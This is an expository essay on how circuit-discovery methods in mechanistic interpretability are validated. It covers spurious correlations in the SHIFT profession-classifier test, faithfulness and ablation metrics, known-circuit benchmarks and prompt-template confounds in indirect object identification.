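# Spurious correlations and the validity of tests for circuit-discovery methods

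## Circuits, spurious correlations and what it means for a test to be valid

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. Much of the field works with circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour. Circuit discovery uses an algorithm to find that subset. Nobody has a verified description of the mechanisms inside a large language model to check a circuit against, so researchers who propose a discovery method must show indirectly that it finds the right parts. A popular way to do this is to use the method for a practical task that seems to require a correct picture of the network's insides.

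The best-known task of this kind is to guess a person's profession from a short biography. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, and it came to rely heavily on gender. In a procedure called SHIFT, they ran a discovery algorithm on the classifier, read through the components it returned, and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The resulting classifier did much better on male nurses and female professors. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, later reported that deleting "he", "she" and other gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies before training works about as well. Deleting words requires no knowledge of the network, so it is unclear what SHIFT's success shows about circuit discovery. Working that out requires a fairly exact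 idea of what a discovery algorithm computes.

### How a discovery algorithm picks a circuit

One can draw any neural network as a graph. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the nodes might be attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. The edges carry the output of one component to the input of a later one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour.

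Most discovery methods follow a workflow that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) drew from how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. In one of its examples, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes the year in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. To find the circuit for this, a researcher writes a dataset of similar sentences and chooses a metric, here the probability the model assigns to "18" or more minus the probability it assigns to "17" or less. The researcher also decides how finely to divide the network (whole layers, attention heads, single neurons) and prepares a second set of sentences in which the starting year does not rule out any ending.

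The researcher then runs the model on an original sentence but replaces one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation on the altered sentence. The component stays in the circuit if this changes the metric a lot, since a component that barely affects the metric probably did little for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues' own algorithm, ACDC, applies this test to connections. It starts at the model's output, works back towards the input, and permanently removes each connection whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. On the year-completion task it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.

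The researcher chooses the dataset, metric, grain, replacement values and threshold, and changing any of them can change the circuit. This is easy to forget when looking at the finished diagram.

The quantity that the interventions measure has a standard name, the indirect effect. Marks and colleagues define it on a pair of inputs, a clean one and a patch one, for a metric $m$ and a component with activation $a$:

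$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" means the researcher sets $a$ to the value it takes on the patch input and runs the rest of the network as usual. In their example, the clean input is "The teacher", the patch input is "The teachers", and the metric is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is".

As an invented example, suppose that the metric for this pair depends on one neuron by the rule $m = a^2 - 3$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation, and that $a$ is 1 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers". On the clean input the metric is $-2$, so the model prefers "is". Setting only this neuron to 2 raises the metric to $1$, which flips the model's preference to "are". The neuron therefore has a large indirect effect of $1 - (-2) = 3$.

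Measuring indirect effects exactly takes a separate run of the model for every component, which becomes very expensive when there are tens of thousands of them. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut based on gradients. A gradient is the slope of the metric with respect to an activation, and one backward pass through the network (the operation that training also relies on) gives the slopes for all components at once. Attribution patching multiplies each slope by the change in activation:

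$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \times (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

In the example, the slope at $a = 1$ is 2 and the activation changes by 1, so the estimate is 2, but the true effect is 3. The estimate is probably still good enough to rank components. The computation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same estimate to connections, pruned the least important ones, and reported better circuits than the existing automated methods produced.

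The estimate can also fail badly. If the neuron had been at 0 on the clean input, the slope and the estimate would both have been 0, although setting the neuron to 2 moves the metric by 4. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of cases where attribution patching misses important components. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most of the network but too low in the earliest layers. They therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations, which takes more compute but was practical on the small model they studied. In the invented example, that average gives 3.1. The early layers matter here because they are where a model mostly handles particular words, such as "she".

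### Features, probes and the spurious cue

Neurons are poor units for a job like removing gender, because a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is one attempt at better units. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a very large learned set. In symbols, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

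$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that direction is present, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is whatever the SAE failed to capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, which leaves most of the $f_i$ at zero on any given word. The learned directions, with their activations, are the SAE's features (many papers call them latents).

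Features have no labels at first, so someone has to look at the texts on which each feature is most active and decide what it represents, such as feminine pronouns or hospital vocabulary. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, but the features still left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance uncaptured. They kept this remainder in the graph as separate nodes, called error terms. A feature circuit is a circuit whose nodes are SAE features and these error terms.

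Ablating a component means switching it off by replacing its activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input. The usual argument for using another input is that zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real text would produce. A biography has no natural counterpart in the way that "teacher" has "teachers", so Marks and colleagues set activations to zero for the profession classifier. Researchers also use ablation to check a finished circuit. They ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, a share they call faithfulness.

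The profession classifier is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's internal activations as input. Training changes the probe but not the language model. Researchers mostly use probes to find out whether the activations contain certain information. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding too much from its presence, since a model may carry information that it never uses. This concern is weaker in the profession case, because the probe is the system that needs fixing.

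The classifier's flaw is that it uses a spurious correlation. The intended signal in the biographies is profession. Gender is a spurious cue because it perfectly predicts the label in the training data, but only because of how the experimenters chose the biographies. A training algorithm cannot determine from such data which of the two to rely on. It would need disambiguating labels, meaning labelled examples in which gender and profession don't follow the training pattern, such as a male nurse labelled as a nurse.

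Average accuracy is a weak guide to whether a classifier still relies on a spurious cue. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and a classifier labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse. It gets the male professors and female nurses right and everyone else wrong, so its average accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as flipping a coin. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the classifier handles worst. It is 0 for the gender classifier and about 50 per cent for the coin. Likewise, an average of 75 per cent could mean 75 per cent in every group, or 100 per cent in three groups and 0 in the fourth. Anyone who claims to have removed a cue should therefore report worst-group accuracy as well as the average.

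### When passing a test means something

A test is valid if passing it requires the ability that its users claim it measures. Psychologists developed this idea, which they call construct validity, for traits like personality that nobody can measure directly, and machine learning researchers have since adopted it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts and found that only 53.4 per cent of the benchmark articles presented any evidence of validity. One of their recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. If a task also requires another skill, its makers should find out how well a model can score with that skill alone.

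Natural language inference offers a clear example of spurious correlations making a test less valid. In this task, a system receives two sentences and has to decide whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that on popular datasets for this task, models could often predict the answer from just one of the sentences, so their scores did not entirely measure the ability to relate the two. Researchers discovered this by withholding half of the input and checking the score, without examining any model's internals.

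Deleting gendered words is a similar check. It has the same aim as SHIFT but doesn't use knowledge of the network, which was the part of SHIFT that was supposed to matter. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the standing problems of interpretability research. Many papers, they write, claim a gain for a new method without comparing it to intuitive alternatives such as purely behavioural methods or an analysis of single neurons.

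*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes a further criterion from measurement theory. Scores meant to reflect one ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores for other things (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with other mathematics benchmarks, there is little reason to think it measures mathematics in particular. By the same reasoning, a method's success at removing gender should correlate with its success at finding the right components elsewhere, and should not depend only on how well it picks out a handful of words.

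A test with a shortcut can still be useful, and a method that passes it may not have taken the shortcut. SHIFT may well have located real machinery for processing gender, but it would have passed the profession test even if it hadn't. Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. The profession test is a reasonable check on the claim that ablating a few dozen chosen features can stop a classifier from relying on gender, because the ablation could have left enough gender information behind to spoil the result, and it didn't. The same result is much weaker support for the claim that circuit discovery finds mechanisms that a word filter would miss.

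Spurious correlations can mislead here through a shortcut in the benchmark, but a circuit can also reflect accidental features of the prompts researchers used to find it, even when no benchmark is involved. Lee and colleagues give a toy example in which an English-to-Spanish translation model must choose a gender for "the doctor" and picks the masculine. Suppose that in the available data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that an intervention shows that one neuron controls the choice. The neuron could represent either doctors or men. If it represents doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a bias worth removing, whereas if it represents men, the model is expressing the person's gender. No experiment on that data can distinguish these explanations, because the two concepts apply to exactly the same sentences.

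Real datasets are rarely this bad, but the workflow allows milder versions of the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this research defines a task such as addition only through a set of examples. The usual algorithms average each connection's score over those examples and return a single circuit, without checking whether the model processes all of them in the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task can lead a model to use different circuits. However, in experiments on five models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that differed in structure but still seemed to perform the same computation. A circuit that changes with the prompts is therefore suspect, but the change alone does not refute it.

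These two problems need different remedies. Researchers can check for a shortcut in the benchmark by running the simplest method that might pass, and choose a harder task if it does. They can check for accidents of the prompts by varying the prompts and seeing which findings hold. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, because a circuit could stay the same under every rewording even if a word filter can pass the test used to score it. Replacing that test with one that no word filter can pass could still leave researchers with a circuit that holds only for one style of sentence.

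In the profession experiment, Marks and colleagues ran their discovery algorithm on the biased training data, where gender and profession coincide perfectly. A feature with a large indirect effect there might matter because it tracks nursing or because it tracks women, and we can't tell which from the size of the effect. So a person had to read the features and judge which had to do with the job.

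## What faithfulness scores and known circuits can establish

Interpreting a circuit's features is useful only if the discovery algorithm returned the right ones. Researchers can check this directly either by measuring the circuit's faithfulness or by running the algorithm on a network whose circuit they already know and measuring how much of it the algorithm recovers.

### Faithfulness and completeness

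Marks and colleagues calculate the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's metric, averaged over a dataset. $m(C)$ is the same metric when every node outside the circuit is set to its average activation over the dataset, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric when every node is set to its average. Because the averages come from sentences of the kind the task uses, they carry some general information about the task, but nothing about any particular sentence. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ means a circuit gets no credit for this general information.

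Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 5 units on average, the fully ablated model by 1, and the circuit by 4. The circuit's faithfulness is $(4-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$. Without subtracting the ablated model's score, it would be 0.8, and an empty circuit would score 0.2.

The faithfulness score can exceed 1, so reading it as a percentage is misleading. Some networks contain components that push against the right answer, and leaving one out of the circuit might raise the circuit's metric to 6 and its faithfulness to 1.25. Conmy and colleagues found that algorithms that optimise a single metric systematically miss these negative components, even where researchers had already found them by hand.

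A circuit can also be perfectly faithful while omitting many of the components that contribute to the task. Suppose a network has two separate pathways, each able to produce the right verb alone. A circuit containing only one of them would still get a perfect faithfulness score. To measure completeness, Marks and colleagues therefore compute the same score for the circuit's complement, which is everything in the model except the circuit. The ideal value is 0. If ablating the circuit in the example above leaves the metric at 1.4, the complement scores 0.1, so the rest of the model can do little of the task alone. In the network with two pathways, the complement would score 1.

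Marks and colleagues validated their feature circuits this way on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used four sentence types. In the simplest, the model must continue "The parents" with either "is" or "are". In harder ones, a distracting noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence was paired with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

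Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour. When the researchers ran the same algorithm on neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. The gap in completeness was similar. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect. Crowdworkers also rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons.

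Marks and colleagues point out a problem with the comparison, which is that some nodes in a feature circuit are error terms. A single error term can carry far more information than a neuron, but nobody can interpret it. Removing the error terms for the residual stream, the running total that every component reads from and adds to, severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing those for attention and MLP layers did less damage.

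They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. The words in the test sentences did not necessarily match those in the discovery sentences, so there was no reason to expect the early, word-specific part of a circuit to carry over. This is reasonable for a study of grammar, but it means the validation does not test the layers that matter most for a cue like "she".

The circuits that people can read are much less faithful than the headline result suggests. For a case study of sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until few enough nodes remained to label by hand. In the resulting 86-node circuit, some features detect the grammatical number of the subject, others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and others promote singular or plural verbs. This explanation is sensible and may well be correct as far as it goes,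 but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

### The choice of ablation

Marks and colleagues used averages for this validation and zeros for the profession classifier. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that such choices make a large difference. A researcher who ablates a circuit has to decide how finely to divide the network, whether to intervene on components, connections or whole paths, what value to substitute, and at which word positions. The researcher must also decide whether to break a working run or repair a broken one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

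Their main case was indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied circuit task for language models. GPT-2 is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". The altered prompts use three different names, so no name is the right answer. Replacing activations with averages or with activations from other prompts removes only information that varies across the dataset. Every IOI prompt calls for a name at the end, so the information that a name comes next remains, and the circuit only has to determine which one. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also determine that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

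Later results support this. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran six discovery algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small and scored each resulting circuit twice, once with the rest of the network's activations patched towards their values on altered prompts and once with those activations set to zero. Three variants of attribution patching tied for first place under patching, with perfect scores of 1.000, but scored 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217 under zeroing. The CD-T algorithm, which traces relevant signals forward through the network without gradients, rose from fourth place under patching (0.894) to first under zeroing (1.000).

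Which algorithm looks best depends on which of these scores a reader sees. We also can't simply choose one ablation and use it everywhere. Zero is an unnatural value for an attention head, but most SAE features are already zero on any given word, so zeroing a feature is arguably less disruptive than zeroing a head.

### Recovering a known circuit

Checking against a known circuit avoids some of this. Conmy and colleagues tested how well three algorithms could recover the full circuits that earlier work had described for five tasks: their own ACDC, Subnetwork Probing (which learns by gradient descent which components to keep) and HISP (which ranks components by an importance score and keeps the top ones). For each threshold, they computed the share of the published circuit's connections that an algorithm found and the share of all other connections that it wrongly included. Plotting the first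 rate against the second gives an ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for an algorithm that separates the two sets perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing.

ACDC had the largest area on three of the five tasks, but the results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny networks with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with those from altered inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when they replaced them with zeros. On IOI, it did worse when it optimised the difference between the two names' scores, the metric from the original study of the task.

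ROC curves can also make an algorithm look better than it is when the circuit is a small part of the network. The published IOI circuit has 1,041 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. An algorithm that found all 1,041 and wrongly included only 3 per cent of the rest would look excellent on an ROC curve, but about 930 connections, nearly half of those it returned, would be wrong.

Conmy and colleagues were more worried that the published circuits they scored algorithms against might be wrong. People found those circuits by hand, and probably included some connections that don't matter while missing others that do, so an algorithm could score worse for being right. Conmy and colleagues therefore also ran the algorithms on networks whose trained weights they had reset, a check that doesn't depend on the published circuits. All three algorithms did better on the trained networks,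 as they should. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also had some success on the reset networks when they replaced activations with zeros, which suggests that they are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

Researchers can reliably know the correct circuit if they build the network to implement it. The tool Tracr does this by compiling a short program directly into a transformer's weights, and it produced the two tiny networks in the ACDC experiments. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their capacity.

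In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to carry out known programs. The basic technique is to run a network on one input while replacing one component's activation with its activation on a second input, and to make the same swap at the corresponding step of the program. Training penalises any difference between the network's output and the program's, so the component comes to play the role of that step.

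This training can still produce a network that relies on components outside its supposed circuit. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the network outputs $a + b - c$, where component $a$ carries $3x+2$ and two spare components, $b$ and $c$, both carry $x$. The output is always correct and swapping $a$ always has the right effect, so the network meets the training objective. But swapping $b$ alone changes the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swap the spare components during training and penalise any change in the output.

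InterpBench contains 86 such networks. Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery algorithms on 16 of them and found that ACDC clearly outperformed the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole components. This advantage was much less clear in Conmy and colleagues' experiments. Attribution patching with averaged slopes, which Marks and colleagues also used, was competitive with ACDC. Plain attribution patching did poorly, even though Syed and colleagues had reported that it found better circuits than existing automated methods.

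Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so it has too few features to need superposition, the packing of many features into fewer dimensions. Superposition is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gupta and colleagues therefore left SAEs out of their comparison. The benchmark provides some evidence about algorithms that select heads and connections, but little about feature circuits.

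### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers can also use known circuits to test faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit can get a higher faithfulness score than another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models and ten tasks from InterpBench.

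Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the full model $M$ and the circuit $S$ assign to possible answers:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A higher $F$ therefore means a closer match. Geng and colleagues then measured held-out behaviour, $Q$, on 100 new prompts. This is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes, except on the year-completion task, where it is the share of valid later years. They always measured $Q$ by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A pair of circuits counts as misranked when the better circuit $B$ and the worse circuit $W$ satisfy

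$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The first experiment used no discovery algorithm. The researchers took a known circuit, replaced between one component and 75 per cent of its components with others from outside it, and compared the resulting circuits. When the substitute activations came from other prompts, faithfulness scores misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs on the four language-model tasks. When the substitutes were zeros, the rate on year completion rose from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, and the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

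The most extreme case was an InterpBench task on which Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuit with these damaged copies. When they replaced activations with zeros, they misranked 71.7 per cent of the pairs, with an average loss of 61 points. Part of this may be due to how the networks were trained. InterpBench training stops spare components from changing the output when someone swaps their activations, but still allows them to contribute a constant amount. Zeros remove that constant, and the built-in circuit may do badly because it was never trained to work without it.

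The researchers then tested four real discovery algorithms: ACDC, plain attribution patching on connections (EAP), EAP with averaged slopes (EAP-IG), and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects connections. They ran each algorithm with 30 random seeds on each of the 14 tasks, for a total of 1,680 outputs, and trimmed every circuit to the size of the known one. The results below are for comparisons between circuits from the same algorithm on the language-model tasks. The figure in brackets is how many percentage points worse the higher-scoring circuit was in the misranked pairs.

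| Algorithm | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

On the InterpBench tasks, the rates with activations from other prompts were lower for EAP (7.2 per cent), EAP-IG (2.5) and ACDC (8.4) but higher for Edge-SP (16.2). The average losses were all below half a point. Changing the metric made little difference on the language-model tasks, where the pooled rate was 18.0 per cent for the score above, and 16.4 and 17.6 per cent for two scores based on the margin between right and wrong answers.

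The rates include ties in the denominator, so they understate how often the score is wrong when one circuit is better. But the losses in the first column are small, and some of these misrankings are probably noise. For a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ is based on 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sets of substitute activations), so a loss of one point is a difference of three answers.

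Others may be cases where two reasonable standards conflict. Suppose the full model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.007, but its top answer is wrong. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has the right top answer but a divergence of 0.69. It's far from obvious that the second circuit describes the model better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer.

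But noise and near-ties can't plausibly explain losses of 12 or 25 points, or why the rates change so much when the same circuits are run with different substitute values. Geng and colleagues attribute these results to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit take inputs from components outside it, so substituting values outside the circuit changes what it computes. A circuit can then score well because it happens to work with the substitute values.

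To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and had a loss of at least half a point. In each case they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. It did in 96 cases, and in 60 of them restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that distortion is the main cause, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per case, and that search might also overturn many correct rankings. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it would not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis and not as a new score.

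Using $Q$ to decide which circuit is better also has limits, because $Q$ measures behaviour under one particular ablation, and a circuit could match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produces them. The experiment does establish that a higher faithfulness score is not a safe reason to choose one circuit over another, particularly when the score comes from zero ablation.

### Batteries of checks

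If no single score is reliable, one could use several. CircuitKIT uses six, which Seth and colleagues call pillars. Its patching and ablation scores have the same form as faithfulness above, but replace $m(\varnothing)$ with the model's score on altered prompts.

| Check | What the researcher does | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Moves everything outside the circuit towards its activations on altered prompts | The behaviour depends on prompt-specific signals from outside the circuit |
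| Ablation | Replaces everything outside with zeros or averages | The circuit works only with support from the rest of the network |
| Stability | Repeats discovery on new samples and measures the overlap | The circuit is an accident of one sample |
| Robustness | Scores the circuit again on paraphrases, prompts with distractors and other altered prompts | The result depends on one way of altering the prompts |
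| Baselines | Compares the circuit with random subgraphs and with the largest weights, at equal size | Any subgraph of that size would do |
| Generalisation | Scores the circuit on a related task without repeating discovery | The circuit fits only the details of one task |

Combining several checks catches problems that one score would miss. Seth and colleagues found an IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, with a perfect patching score. The result was also fairly stable, since circuits found with different seeds had an average overlap of 0.81 (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit). But the circuit's ablation score was only 0.244, and it did just 1.2 times as well as a random subgraph of the same size. The patching and stability checks alone would have left a researcher far too confident in the circuit.

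They also compared circuits with the 15 attention heads in the published account of IOI in GPT-2 Small. The CD-T circuit, which scored 0.894 and 1.000, had none of those heads among its top 15 components, 12 of which were MLP layers. This could mean that a circuit can be faithful without containing the real mechanism. It could also mean that the published account is incomplete, or that a list of only heads is an unfair standard for a circuit made mostly of MLP layers. Neither the scores nor the comparison with the published account is enough to tell which explanation is correct.

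*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) applies a smaller set of tests to circuits found by reinforcement learning. A trained policy removes connections from GPT-2 Small and is rewarded for circuits that stay small and faithful. Khadka ran three checks out of concern that the policy might game this reward. Recovery is the share of published components that the circuit contains. People found those components without using the reward, so high recovery helps to rule out a circuit that merely exploits the score. The necessity check is whether the behaviour collapses when the circuit is ablated from the full model, which rules out a circuit that the model can do without. The specificity check is whether a random subgraph of the same size fails. If it does, size alone does not explain the score.

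The results look impressive. Khadka applied the policy to seven behaviours that were not used to train it. In one of them, GPT-2 completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", and the circuit for this task contained all seven published components. When Khadka ablated the circuit, faithfulness stayed between −0.05 and 0.04 on all seven tasks. It was 0.00 for the random subgraphs.

However, a circuit that is too large can still pass all three checks. Adding useless connections to a good circuit can only raise its recovery, since Khadka counts the published components a circuit includes and ignores the unpublished ones. The behaviour usually still won't survive when the larger circuit is ablated, and a random subgraph of a few hundred connections out of 32,000 will still fail. The circuit for "he" had 628 connections, which could easily touch a large share of the model's 156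 heads and MLP layers, so finding seven particular ones among them is less impressive than it sounds.

This happens in practice. ACDC found a circuit for the same task with 67 connections and a faithfulness of 0.94, while Khadka's policy still kept 390 connections after further training on that task, with a faithfulness of 0.99. The extra connections may contribute something, but much of the larger circuit is evidently unnecessary for most of the behaviour. Khadka reports this and also compares the policy's circuits with the same number of connections chosen by attribution score, which is a harder test than comparison with random subgraphs. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks, which is better evidence that it selects connections well.

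### From internal checks to downstream tasks

None of these checks shows whether people have interpreted the components correctly. A feature can belong in a circuit and strongly affect the output but still have the wrong label. Faithfulness would be the same if every feature labeled "plural subject" really detected words ending in "s". This is a serious gap for feature circuits, because their main advantage is supposed to be that people can interpret the features.

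A downstream task can test whether people have interpreted a circuit's features correctly. Marks and colleagues argue that circuits made of heads or neurons are too hard to interpret for many practical purposes, and they present SHIFT as an example of what features make possible. In SHIFT, a person decides which features to remove from a classifier based on what they appear to mean. If those interpretations are badly wrong, the classifier should fail to improve. The test uses labelled biographies, so it requires neither a published circuit nor a network with a simple program built into it.

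Context distortion is also less of a problem here. When researchers measure faithfulness, they ablate most of the network to learn about a model that normally runs intact, and the ablation can mislead them about that model. With SHIFT, the ablated classifier is the one people want to use. If switching off the gender features disturbs the rest of the network, the damage shows up in the classifier's accuracy on male nurses and female professors.

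## Circuits that depend on the prompts used to find them

Faithfulness scores and SHIFT both start from a circuit that an algorithm found on one set of prompts. Testing the circuit on more prompts of the same kind won't reveal whether it depends on a feature those prompts just happen to share.

### What a template holds constant

Researchers usually write prompts for a circuit study by filling in templates. A typical prompt for indirect object identification (IOI) is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary" as the answer. The main discovery set in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) has 96 prompts that put different names, places and objects into one template of this form. Two other templates serve as a check on wording. In the main template, the recipient's name always comes first, so a model could get every prompt right by repeating the first name, without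 working out who gave what to whom.

The usual remedy is to vary the order of the names. Researchers call the order above ABBA and the reverse ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") BABA, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses an equal mix of the two. This removes one cue but leaves others, as three simple rules for choosing the answer show:

| Prompt | First name | Name that appears once | Name other than the giver |
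|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | Right | Right | Right |
| BABA | Wrong | Right | Right |
| ABBA, with "Mary was talking on the phone" before "John gave" | Right | No such name | Right |

A dataset that mixes ABBA and BABA cannot distinguish between the last two rules, but adding the filler sentence makes this possible because it mentions Mary a second time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that GPT-2 Small gets 98.8 per cent of ABBA prompts and 99.6 per cent of BABA prompts right, but only 68.4 per cent of prompts with the filler. Accuracy may drop simply because the longer prompt is harder, but it would also be expected to drop if GPT-2 relies partly on how often each name appears.

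The corrupted prompt, whose activations replace the originals during discovery, can also hide a cue. The standard choice for IOI replaces the second "John" with a random name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". GPT-2's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so they are identical in both versions throughout the first clause. Swapping them changes nothing, so every component has an indirect effect of exactly zero at those words, whatever it does there.

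Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 5 units. Components that detect the repeated "John" contribute 3, and components that favour whichever name came first contribute 2. The corrupted prompt removes the 3 but leaves the 2, because Mary still comes first, so the algorithm finds only the components that detect repetition. The faithfulness score can't reveal this omission because it subtracts the score of the fully ablated model, which is also 2, so the circuit gets $(5-2)/(5-2) = 1$. If the researcher had instead swapped the two names in the first clause, the algorithm would have found the components that track name order and might have barely detected the others.

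*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits without using corrupted prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts from the attention heads and other components that directly affect the answer. To find the signals from earlier components that made a head attend to a particular word, it removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals. Because the method needs only one run of the model on one prompt, the researchers could trace a separate circuit for every prompt and see which ones were similar.

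The IOI circuits fell into well-defined clusters. In GPT-2 they depended heavily on the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads often appeared in different clusters but received different signals, so a list of heads would have missed part of the difference. ACC++ explains only why heads attend where they do, and a model computes more than that. But the clusters are still useful evidence that GPT-2 handles the two name orders differently, because the difference between them cannot come from the choice of corrupted prompt.

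### Testing a circuit on other variants of its task

If a circuit is specific to the prompts used to find it, it should do worse on other versions of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model must output the contents of one box. The IOI variants change the order of the names, add a third person, insert the filler sentence, use the passive, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

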